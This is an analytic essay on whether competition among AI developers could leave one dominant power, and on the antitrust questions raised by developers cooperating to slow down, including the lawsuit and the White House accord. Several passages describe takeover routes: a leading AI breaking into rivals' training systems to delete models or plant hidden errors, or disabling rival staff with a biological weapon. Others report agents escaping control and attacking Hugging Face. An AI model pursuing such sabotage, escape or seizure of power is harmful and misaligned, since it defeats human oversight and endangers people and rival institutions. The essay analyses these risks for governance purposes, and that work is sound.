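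Cotra proposes two rules and an outside party to check compliance. Companies would have to sell any model they use internally to whoever wants it, and train their models to obey the law rather than the company. The first rule would stop a company from keeping an overwhelming advantage to itself. It would also have forced Anthropic to choose between selling Mythos Preview to everyone and not using it at all, which is hard to reconcile with the security case for Glasswing. A weaker rule could limit the required sales to governments and vetted rivals. The second rule doesn't conflict with that security case, but the outside party would have to be able to detect hidden loyalties in a model.

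Governments can also bargain as customers. When Anthropic would not let the military use its model without limits, the US Defense Department declared the company a "supply chain risk", according to Happy Mag's *Anthropic locks down its most powerful AI yet with Project Glasswing*. A judge hearing the dispute questioned the blacklisting in March 2026, according to a PYMNTS headline. A government's threat to stop buying is credible only while other suppliers can do the work, so a ministry that wants to keep this bargaining power should pay for at least two suppliers, even if one is slightly worse.

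Most countries can't give orders to an American company, and their access also depends on American policy, as the June controls showed. They could train their own models or run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. No supplier can switch off an open-weight model from abroad, but it would be somewhat weaker. In 2025, the Institute found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leaders on cyber tasks. It has since measured a smaller gap, though it doesn't claim they will match the latest jump. Other researchers' results, which the Institute cites, imply that the length of software task the best models can handle has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate, a model six months behind could handle tasks only about 37 percent as long. That may be enough to find flaws in a ministry's own software, but a country facing attackers with the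 newest models would probably still want an American supplier as well.

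## Would competition among AI developers leave one dominant power?

A ministry can use the rivalry between two AI suppliers to its advantage only while both are worth using. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability, now compete hard for customers, chips and researchers. If Cotra is right that a lead of a few months could turn into a huge difference in ability, this competition might leave one company far ahead of the rest, though a company can have such a lead without having power over anyone.

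### Market leader, best model, strongest power

An AI developer leads the market if it earns more than its rivals, and leads in capability if it has the best model. To be dominant in Nozick's sense, it would have to be able to overrule everyone by force, including governments. In Nozick's market, the same agency has all three advantages, because agencies sell the ability to win fights, so the strongest agency has the best product and attracts the most clients. AI developers mostly sell help with work such as programming and writing, so a developer could have one of these advantages without the others.

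A developer's sales give it a lead in capability only if it turns the revenue into better models faster than its rivals do. To gain power from that lead, it also needs a model that can defeat other people's defences, or governments so dependent on its model that they can't refuse its demands. It could fail at either stage. A company might sell the most by offering a cheap, convenient, second-best model, and an army might be able to stop anything that the company with the best model tried to do with it.

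The usual terms for the last stage come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). A project has a decisive strategic advantage if it is far enough ahead to take complete control of the world. The result could be a singleton, a world in which a single agency makes the final decisions and can prevent any challenge to itself. That agency could be a company, an AI or a world government that everyone had agreed to. Nozick's dominant agency has a similar position within one geographical area.

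### How a leader could pull away

The most familiar reason to expect one winner is that training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of chips, and a company with more revenue can buy more of them. Its next model is then better, which brings in more customers. Its rivals face something like the declining spiral that ruins Nozick's weaker agencies.

The blogger Beren, in a speculative essay on whether the future belongs to one AI or many, gives a reason to think that money buys less of a lead than this suggests. Developers have to double the resources they put into training for each further step, meaning a fixed reduction in a model's errors. A company that spends twice as much as its rival is one step ahead, and it stays one step ahead if both double their spending. To get three steps ahead, it has to spend eight times as much as its rival. If there are only two companies and both spend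 the same share of their revenue on training, the leader's advantage grows only if customers keep moving to it. To go from one step ahead to three, its share of the market must rise from 67 to 89 percent.

AI that speeds up AI research could have a much larger effect. Researchers call the extreme case recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a better successor. Beren argues that a leader would need its AI's ability to double in much less time than its rivals need to catch up. Suppose that a rival follows the leader along exactly the same path, four months behind:

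| Time in which ability doubles | Leader's ability as a multiple of the rival's |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 |
| 4 months | 2 |
| 1 month | 16 |
| 2 weeks | About 400 |

The lead is four months in every row, but it looks decisive only in the lower rows. Early writers on the subject, especially Eliezer Yudkowsky, assumed doubling times between seconds and hours. Beren thinks this is unlikely for systems like today's, because training a successor commonly takes three to six months. A developer four months ahead would then have time for about one extra generation of models. He allows that an AI might learn new skills as it worked, or improve the software around its model without retraining it, and either would be much quicker.

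Returns might also diminish, with each improvement making the next harder to find. Suppose that ability grows with the square of the time spent on research. A developer that has spent 12 months is then 2.25 times as able as one that has spent eight, but once the leader has spent five years, the same four-month lead makes it only 1.15 times as able. Beren suspects that returns do diminish, since progress in AI has been fairly steady while the number of people and chips devoted to it has grown rapidly. As a counterexample, he points to chips, which improved exponentially for decades, apparently without exponential growth in the industry's spending and staff for that whole time.

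Self-improvement also does little by itself to lengthen a lead. When the rival reaches the leader's present level in four months, it will have equally good AI to help with its own research, and its progress should speed up just as the leader's did. The lead in months grows only if the leader has something the rival will still lack then, such as more chips, better staff or a well-kept secret.

### How the others catch up

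AI developers have not kept secrets for long so far. In September 2024, OpenAI made a breakthrough with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and finds that the best score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this kind of reasoning. Yet Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored all of OpenAI's earlier reasoning models in March 2025, so OpenAI's lead in reasoning models lasted only about six and a half months.

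Companies that publish their models' weights make imitation easier still. Since January 2026, according to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. But at 14 points a year, gaining 8 points takes nearly seven months, and GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which Epoch AI uses to illustrate the gap, came out more than eight months apart. The lag evidently depends on how it is measured, and four months may be too low an estimate.

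Even eight months is a short time to recover the cost of a model. The best open models that run on a home computer's graphics chip are a year or less behind the frontier, and Epoch AI concludes that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of capability. It has to keep improving its models or offer something else, such as software that fits well into a customer's business. This weakens the loop in which revenue pays for better models, because customers will soon be able to get last year's best model for little more than the cost of running it. But the argument depends on somebody paying to train the open models. If the companies that now give them away stopped, imitation would become slower and more expensive.

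Customers can also keep the market open by using several suppliers, as Cisco and CrowdStrike do for cyber defence. A bank that sends each task to whichever model does it best will give a rival some business as soon as the rival's model does even one of those tasks best. Nozick's clients can't easily divide their business this way, because part-time protection is of little use to them. The bank has less choice if it builds its systems so closely around one model that switching means rebuilding them.

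Staff take knowledge with them when they change companies, but this doesn't always help the weaker companies. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, a younger company she had helped found, to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI. If the leading companies can offer higher pay and more chips, free movement of staff may concentrate talent at those companies as readily as it spreads ideas.

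Governments may be the largest obstacle to a private developer becoming dominant. In June 2026, the American government showed by an order that it could legally make a leading developer switch off its best models without a fight. But governments that feared a foreign competitor might push their own developers to combine.

### What happens to a four-month lead

Suppose that a developer is four months ahead, that its advantages in research widen the lead by 5 percent a month, and that imitation narrows it by 2 percent a month. The lead after *t* months is then

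lead = 4 × (1 + 0.05 − 0.02)ᵗ

The lead doubles from four months to eight in about 23 months. If the two rates are reversed, it halves to two months in about the same time. Nobody has measured either rate, and a difference of a few percentage points a month determines whether the leader pulls away or rivals catch up.

Even in the favourable case, the lead grows slowly. If the frontier keeps rising by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, an eight-month lead amounts to about 9 points, only slightly more than the average gap between closed and open-weight models in 2026. That gap did not let the developers of closed models give orders to anyone. At the same rates, the lead would take about five years to grow to two years.

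The example also assumes that a longer lead gains more each month. Suppose instead that the leader's extra chips and staff add a fixed 0.2 months to its lead every month, which is 5 percent of the original four months, while imitation still removes 2 percent of the current lead. The lead starts growing at the same rate as before, but it never exceeds ten months, because at that length imitation removes as much as the chips and staff add. One developer can leave the rest behind permanently only if being ahead makes it easier to get further ahead and imitation is too weak to cancel that effect.

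### Who has been ahead since 2023

OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score on the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI reports that the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) dates these findings to early July 2026.

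The 17 changes overstate how often companies overtook one another, because a company can replace its own model. Epoch AI's list of leading reasoning models shows four changes from o1-mini in September 2024 to o3-pro the following year. OpenAI replaced its own model in two of them, Google overtook OpenAI once, and OpenAI retook the lead once. If companies were replacing their own models in half of all 17 changes, they overtook each other eight or nine times in 28 months. That is still frequent, and it doesn't look like a market in which the leader's advantage compounds.

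By mid-2026, several companies had models with similar scores:

| Company | Model | Released | Score | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.3 | 158 to 170 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161.0 | 158 to 169 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 155.1 | 153 to 163 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 154.6 | 151 to 162 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.2 | 151 to 160 |
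| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 (open weights) | June 2026 | 152.7 | 149 to 160 |

The difference between OpenAI and Anthropic is far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. OpenAI and Google differ by 6 points, or a little over five months of progress at the recent pace. GLM-5.2 scored slightly less than Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was then seven months old. This again suggests that open-weight models lag by more than four months, although the uncertainty ranges are wide enough to allow almost any lag.

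The scores are less informative about models that developers keep to themselves. Epoch AI's data lists Google's AI co-mathematician as unreleased, with no score. A company that stopped selling its best model and used it only for research could therefore build a lead that the index did not show. It would give up revenue, but its rivals would find the model harder to copy.

### Has AI research begun to feed itself?

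AI already writes much of the code for new AI. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff wrote their own code until 2023, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and from 2025 had coding agents that could write whole files. By early 2026, according to a TIME report cited in Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*, Claude was writing 70 to 90 percent of the code used to develop Anthropic's future models.

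This need not mean that research goes several times as fast. Suppose that researchers used to spend 40 percent of their time writing code, and that Claude now does 80 percent of that writing instantly. This saves them 32 percent of their time, so they can do about 1.5 times as much. If Claude wrote all the code, they could do about 1.7 times as much. To double the pace, AI would have to do half of their work, including choosing experiments and interpreting results. Researchers would still have to wait for chips to run the experiments.

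The index doesn't yet show a runaway process either. Epoch AI describes the rise since September 2024 as linear, whereas strong feedback should make the line curve upwards. This is weak evidence, because points on the index needn't represent equal amounts of progress. A steady 14 points a year could be consistent with accelerating progress if each point were harder to gain than the last. It could also mean that AI's help with research is only just making up for harder problems.

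Anthropic is not alone in this. Transformer notes that OpenAI said its GPT-5.3-Codex had helped to build itself. If all the leading developers automate their research at about the same time, they all speed up, and the gap between them, measured in months, need not change. The danger of a single winner arises if one developer automates research well before the others, or has many more chips on which to run its artificial researchers.

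### From the best model to the last word

If one developer does get far ahead, its AI or the people who control it must still turn that lead into power before a competitor catches up. Beren considers several ways of doing this and thinks the quickest is to break into the computers on which rivals train their models. An attacker could delete the models or plant small errors that slow the rivals' work unnoticed. An attacker might also try to kill or disable rivals' employees, perhaps with a biological weapon. Ordinary politics would be too slow for a race that companies win by months, because elections are years apart. Buying up all the chips or hiring away every rival's staff would probably be too slow as well.

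A break-in would succeed only if the leader's attack beat defences built with models a few months older. Beren thinks defenders generally have the advantage but suspects that a true superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly everything, would be a formidable attacker. Defenders have been finding many flaws. Epoch AI reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Those disclosures don't show how many flaws remain for a better model to find.

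The leader might not need a sudden attack, because it could end up stronger than all the others by growing faster. Large human organisations tend to suffer from poor communication and staff who pursue their own interests, which is partly why Medellín's larger criminal groups don't absorb the smaller gangs. Beren expects that copies of one AI could share information much faster than people and would have less reason to work against one another. An AI might therefore keep benefiting from its size long after a company or an empire would have stopped.

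Beren doubts that this would produce a singleton, mainly because the others can unite. He compares this to strategy games such as *Civilization*, in which a player with more land can support more soldiers and so take more land. The leader usually wins this way against computer opponents, but human opponents anticipate it and form an alliance against him.

How long rivals have to organise against a leader depends on how much faster it grows. Suppose the leader has 40 percent of the total strength and three rivals have 20 percent each, so it can defeat any one of them but not all three together. If it grows by 5 percent a month while they grow by 2 percent, it matches their combined strength after 14 months, which may be long enough for them to organise. If its strength doubles every two weeks while theirs stays the same, it matches them in about eight days.

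An alliance also requires the rivals to notice the danger, agree on it and trust one another. Beren admits that this is easier in a game, where players communicate instantly and care only about winning. Companies might prefer to make a deal with the leader. A victorious alliance could also become the dominant power, as an alliance of Nozick's agencies could. Beren leans weakly towards a lasting balance among a few powerful AIs. His argument is good if the leader is only months ahead and grows slowly enough for others to react, but weak if the leader grows fast without anyone noticing.

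### What the formal models leave out

Economists have modelled powerful AI mathematically, but the best-known results depend on assumptions that determine much of the answer. Gans's *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), written before today's large language models existed, starts from a "jungle" economy, in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. If an AI is stronger than every person and can always use more resources, it ends up with all the resources. However, the model excludes alliances, so it leaves out Beren's main obstacle to a single winner.

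Gans then considers an AI that starts with no power and must spend resources to acquire it. Suppose that people own ten units of resources, spread evenly from the weakest person to the strongest, and that the AI must spend 2*s*² units to become stronger than a fraction *s* of them. It takes 10*s* units from those people and keeps 10*s* − 2*s*² after its spending. This is largest when *s* is 1, so the AI overpowers everyone and keeps eight units. If it must spend 10*s*² units instead, it does best to stop at *s* = 0.5, where it keeps 2.5 units. Whether the AI overpowers everyone depends on whether it would take more from the strongest people than it would spend to overpower them.

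The paper's most original argument is that an AI can have a reason to stop seeking power even when power is easy to gain. Suppose that an AI whose goal is to make paperclips can become more powerful only by building a second AI that specialises in gaining power. The second AI would be stronger and have its own goal, so it would take everything and leave nothing for paperclips. The first AI would face the same problem that people face with AI, so it would choose not to build the second one.

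This argument is clever but doesn't offer much security. An AI that could improve itself directly, or build a successor with exactly the same goal, would have nothing to fear from doing so. A person or company could also build the power-seeking AI without involving the paperclip AI. Gans's economy starts with only one AI, so it can't show how competing developers would affect one another.

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, allows for competitors but takes their number as given. His AIs care nothing for people and are too strong for anyone to punish. People produce something the AIs want, and can move part of their production from one AI's territory to another's. An AI that steals everything gains *S* at once but only *s* in each later period, because people flee. If it takes a smaller amount, *T*, people stay and it can take the same again every period.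 It does better to restrain itself if

δ × (*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

where δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value the AI places on a gain in the next period relative to the same gain now. If *S* is 100, *s* is 10 and *T* is 40, the AI holds back whenever δ is at least two thirds.

Thompson next supposes that a single AI rules everyone and nobody can leave. People who lose everything have little reason to go on producing, so a patient monopolist also takes only part of their output, as a tax. The condition for this is the same as under competition. In the model, people lose the same amount per period under a patient monopolist as under patient competitors. Competition helps them only if the AI is impatient, by giving them somewhere to flee. Thompson still expects people to do worse under a monopolist, which is plausible because in reality nothing would force it to keep its tax as low as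 a competitor's.

Finally, he considers an AI that has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many AIs have insecure claims to the same people. People would then produce only enough to live on until the AI paid them in advance. This case suggests that many insecure rulers can be worse than one secure ruler. Similarly, rebels in Congo began to plunder residents once they could no longer tax them.

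All of this requires that people produce something worth taking. Thompson argues that even an AI that was better than people at everything would leave some work to them, because its own time would be more valuable elsewhere. But people also use land and energy, and if an AI could get more from those resources than people's work was worth, it would have no reason to leave people enough to live on, however patient it was. The competing AIs in Thompson's model also never fight, merge or outgrow one another, so the model can explain how one ruler or several might treat people, but not which outcome is more likely.

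### Would one AI be safer than many?

Some people who expect a single winner see advantages in it. A singleton that shared human values could stop anyone from building a dangerous rival, and it would face no competitive pressure to abandon those values. Among many AIs, those that spent resources on people might be outcompeted by those that spent everything on growth. Beren worries that even a world that began with well-behaved AIs could drift this way, since any random change in an AI's values would probably take it further from people's.

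The case for many AIs is that developers could learn from mistakes. The makers of a singleton would have to get its values right the first time, and engineers have rarely solved a hard problem without trial and error. Beren doubts that the safety researchers of 2015 could have worked out how to make GPT-4 behave, because almost nobody had predicted what such a model would be like. Companies managed it reasonably well after years of practice on weaker models. If there were many AIs of similar strength, the others might also contain one that went wrong, as societies contain criminals. Containment works only if defence is at least roughly as easy as attack and most of the AIs behave well.

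A singleton would also permanently end people's freedom to switch protectors, which Friedman and Rothbard rely on as a check. Even a kind singleton would decide for itself how much property and freedom people kept. Several AIs would preserve that check only if people could actually choose between them. Most villagers in eastern Congo could not choose between protectors.

Beliefs about which outcome is likely may also help bring it about. In his newsletter, the Anthropic co-founder Clark quotes a report in which national strategy depends partly on whether a decisive advantage is possible. A country that thinks it is, and expects to stay ahead, may decide to act alone. Likewise, companies that expect the winner to take everything have good reason to hurry and skimp on safety. Being careful is less risky for a company if falling a few months behind would lose it only some market share.

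Beren points out that good computer security, which protects developers from a dangerous AI, would also stop a well-behaved AI from disabling dangerous competitors. Precautions that make a takeover harder therefore make it more likely that many AIs will survive, including some that nobody would want. Someone who thought a singleton would probably be bad might even want the trailing developers to race, since a closer race would leave the winner less time to take control.

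## Is cooperation between AI developers to slow down a safety measure or a cartel?

People inside the AI companies also complain of the pressure to race. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a public statement that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. They asked the government to support a worldwide effort to slow the automation of AI development. In September, leaders of four of the largest developers publicly backed the idea of slowing down together. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that some of their customers sued them six days later.

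### Amodei's proposal and the replies

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, he wrote it mainly because AI was speeding up AI research so much that safety research could not keep up, and because in July OpenAI had lost control of agents that attacked the software platform Hugging Face.

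Amodei wanted to slow development rather than stop it, and he proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access much like an employee's, as bank supervisors do in large banks. They would check its safety practices and report incidents as they happened. Anthropic committed to this at once. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits. For example, if a model could break into computers at a certain rate, its developer might have to pass agreed safety tests before training it further or releasing it. The companies might also limit their computing power or how far they let AI improve AI. Finally, governments would extend the limits worldwide, including to undemocratic countries, with inspections to catch violations.

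A company can let in evaluators without asking its competitors, but joint limits require the companies to agree. Amodei acknowledged that such an agreement was legally difficult. He wrote that the government didn't need to take part in the companies' talks, but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day. The news agency ANI reported that Musk replied "Dario is right" and that Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Altman also welcomed federal safety rules, but wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work. Letting in evaluators does not require an exemption, but it is less safe to assume the same of joint limits.

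### The customers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They argue that the companies agreed to improve their models more slowly than they would have if they were competing, and that subscribers therefore get less for their money.

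The plaintiffs object only to the companies agreeing among themselves to slow down. They accept that each company may slow down by itself, and that all of them may ask Congress for regulation or even an exemption. They don't deny that AI is dangerous, and their lead lawyer says it could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety.

The subscribers' first difficulty is proving that there was an agreement. An essay and some friendly replies set no limit and no date. But courts sometimes infer an agreement from conduct, and Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes two recent cases in which customers accused casino hotels of fixing room rates through shared pricing software. One appeals court let the case against Atlantic City hotels proceed, partly because the hotels allegedly knew that their competitors were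 feeding private data into the same system. The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind the California court, had upheld the dismissal of the Las Vegas case. So the subscribers will probably need evidence beyond public statements, for example that the companies exchanged private plans or delayed models against their own interests.

Consumers who sue must also show that the agreement harmed them. In a case about Google's deals to be the default search engine, a judge dismissed consumers' claims that the deals had held back innovation, because they had no evidence that they would otherwise have had better search engines. It would be similarly hard to prove that a better chatbot would have existed by now, unless a company had delayed a finished model because of the agreement.

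By December 2026 the case was still at an early stage. SpaceXAI had tried to separate itself from the other defendants and move the dispute to private arbitration, and the plaintiffs opposed both (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In November the judge refused to let the company split off (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling doesn't settle whether anyone made an unlawful agreement.

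Other plaintiffs want the opposite. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop* reports that four nonprofits sued the same companies and Meta in a California state court on 12 November, asking a judge to bar all five from developing or deploying new models. The two suits are more compatible than they look, since a company that stops under a court order is not colluding.

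### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the law that Singh thought Glasswing might break, forbids agreements that restrain trade unreasonably. American courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal *per se*, which means they condemn them without examining their effects. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. Bakers who agree to bake less bread can't defend the agreement by showing that people would be healthier if they ate less of it. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

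Competitors can often justify a restriction if a legitimate joint project needs it. For example, two developers might build a shared test for dangerous abilities and each promise not to train its models on the answers. The promise restricts them both, but the test would be useless without it. A promise to train no larger model for a year would be harder to defend, because the test would work just as well without it. Holland & Knight similarly thinks a court would look more favorably on companies that invested jointly in safety research but each set their own timetable than on companies that promised to slow down together.

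Good intentions don't make an agreement legal if a court sees it as a plain restriction on output. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an association had forbidden engineers to compete on price, and argued that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was harmful. AI developers would have to argue instead that safety is part of what customers are buying, so cooperation gives customers a better product. This is a reasonable argument for shared tests. It is weaker for a slowdown, because customers who want a more cautious company can already choose one, though this reasoning leaves out people who never buy AI but would suffer in an accident.

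Existing safe harbours help only a little. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason, and companies that report their venture to the government are liable for actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. But the act generally doesn't cover agreements that restrict a member's research outside the venture, as a pacing agreement would.

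A 2014 statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is more useful for sharing warnings. The agencies said that companies could usually exchange technical information about cyberattacks without raising antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes the statement as a good model for reports of AI incidents and flaws, but notes that the statement doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate release dates or the pace of development. Such statements also don't stop private lawsuits, although judges may find them persuasive.

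### The European car-emissions case

In the closest precedent, the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in 2021 for colluding with Daimler over cleaner diesel cars. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the cartel. The three companies had held technical meetings for years about systems that spray a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. They agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills. Each company could have cleaned the exhaust better than the law required, but the agreement assured it that the others would not try to.

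The carmakers had not fixed prices or divided up customers. This was the first time the Commission had treated a limit on technical development alone as a cartel. But it accepted the engineers' discussions of a common design for the AdBlue filler neck, joint work on quality standards for the liquid, and a shared software platform for dosing it.

The carmakers' case suggests that any private agreement to hold back AI capabilities would be legally risky, at least in Europe, but it is fairly encouraging for shared safety tests. The comparison is imperfect because the carmakers suppressed a feature that protected the public, while the AI developers say they want to slow down to protect it. European law also allows some restrictive agreements that bring technical progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit. But the companies would have to show that the restriction was indispensable,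 which would be hard if each could make its models safe on its own.

### The argument over an exemption

The developers argue that they need a waiver because no company can safely go slowly while the others race, and because even discussing the problem could get them sued. Days after Amodei's essay, such a lawsuit was filed.

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," meaning that established companies would be protecting themselves from newcomers. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, had made a similar accusation in October 2025, saying that Anthropic was frightening people to get rules that suited it and hurt start-ups. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator and harsh critic of AI companies, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from antitrust laws so that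 they could collaborate. His worry is essentially Cowen's collusion dilemma, that companies allowed to cooperate on safety could use that permission to stifle competition.

Many antitrust lawyers think the developers don't need an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, says that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, has invited the developers to bring him specific concerns. Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

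The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put this question to a group of experts in November. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. Several suggested business review letters, which Singh had also proposed for Glasswing. One warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that kept out competitors. The experts' approach is convincing for warnings and shared tests, but it is much less useful if all the developers must slow down, because a letter can't make a reluctant company join or stop a customer from suing.

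Other critics want public authorities to take charge. One of the Chamber's experts argued that the leading developers had already shown they lack the incentive to keep people safe, so the government should regulate them in advance. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a "ruse" and proposes a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership.

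An exemption came closer to passing than these objections suggest. Gold's (2026) *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Neither appears to have become law by early December, when Congress had not yet settled the final defence bill.

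### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models, for example to stop them from hacking other systems. An internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks the team, and independent board members review the results.

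The accord is voluntary. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal means of enforcement, although Trump called it "morally binding". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

In early December the accord was still mostly a set of promises. At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have their board committees meet by then.

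None of the commitments the two law firms describe requires a company to slow down. Each company mainly agrees to supervise itself, which carries little antitrust risk. But the signatories also agreed to meet regularly, and those meetings could become evidence in a lawsuit if the companies discussed release dates.

### Which parts would hold without enforcement?

By Caplan and Stringham's test, an agreement is self-enforcing if each party gains by keeping it. Only some parts of Amodei's proposal pass this test. Somebody would have to punish companies that break the other parts, and could use the same power against honest competitors.

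Incident reports do well on this test. Suppose that an AI agent escapes the sealed system where a developer is testing it. Warning competitors would cost the developer $1 million in staff time and embarrassment. The warning would reduce the chance of a similar accident at another company by one percentage point, and such an accident would cost the first developer $300 million through lost public trust and emergency restrictions. The warning is therefore worth $3 million to the first developer, even if it gets nothing in return.

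A developer might sometimes profit more by staying quiet about its accidents, because a competitor that later had an accident might lose customers to it. The developers could then share accident reports with each other and send none to a company that hid its own. Each would have a selfish reason to keep reporting, as long as it valued the others' warnings more than keeping its own accidents secret.

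Slowing down is different. Suppose that four developers each earn 10 a year if they all go slowly. A developer that races gains 3 by having a better model, but the added risk of a serious accident costs each of the four developers 2 on average. If one races, it earns 11 and the others earn 8. If all four race, each earns 5. They would all be better off going slowly, yet each earns 1 more by racing, whatever the others do.

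Developers can still slow down somewhat without an agreement. If a developer lost 4 instead of 2 from its own accidents when it raced, it would choose to slow down. OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack, although by then it had more to lose from a second incident than its competitors did.

The four developers might also hold one another to an agreement by threatening to race again. A company that cheated would gain 1 in the first year but lose 5 in every later year, so even a fairly impatient company would keep its word. But the threat works only if the others notice the cheating. It also fails if the cheater can turn its head start into a lead that nobody can close, because it would then have little to fear if the others raced again.

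A fifth developer that never joined would be harder still to restrain. It is already racing, so the members can't deter it by threatening to race too. They would need another way to restrain it, such as persuading chipmakers or cloud companies not to serve it. Suppose the fifth developer is as careful as the members but takes business worth 1 a year from each of them. Shutting it out would make nobody safer, but it would earn the members a total of 4 a year. A refusal to supply chips would work as well against this company as against a reckless one.

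### Designs that leave room for newcomers

The best designs would take the decision about whom to exclude away from the companies that would profit from it. What this requires differs from one part of the proposal to another:

| Part of the proposal | Would a company do it alone? | How it could shut out newcomers | A safer design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Often | Members refuse to send them warnings | Any developer that reports accidents also receives reports |
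| Outside evaluators | Anthropic has promised to | Evaluators have no time for small companies | Several evaluators, registered with a public body |
| Safety tests before further training | Sometimes, if customers demand them | The tests are too expensive or suit only members' methods | A public body sets the tests, with lower fees for small companies |
| Limits on computing power or pace | Seldom | Suppliers refuse to serve them | The law sets the limits and a court enforces them |

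Outside evaluators can make a slowdown more credible by detecting hidden training, but they could also pass information between competitors. An evaluator that worked inside four companies would know all their plans, much as the hotels' software received all their prices. It should therefore tell the public whether each company is following the rules, without telling any company what the others intend to build or release.

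The cost of testing could exclude newcomers even if everyone faced the same rules. A $20 million test would take 0.1% of a company's revenue if it earns $20 billion a year, but 20% if it earns $100 million. This is the most plausible form of the moat that Ferguson and Sacks warn about.

Proposed federal laws try to avoid the problem Sacks alleges by exempting small companies. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind Anthropic's draft applies to a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House introduced in July, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). These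 thresholds weaken Sacks's charge, since most start-ups would fall below them, but they give less protection to a newcomer that grows large enough to challenge the leaders.

Anthropic's draft also gives the final decision to a court. Registered evaluators would have 72 hours to report certain imminent dangers to the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge to halt a model, and no competitor would have a vote. But the judge could act only against a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and only if the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escaped model. This could stop a particular dangerous model, but it wouldn't produce the industry-wide slowdown that Amodei's essay called for.

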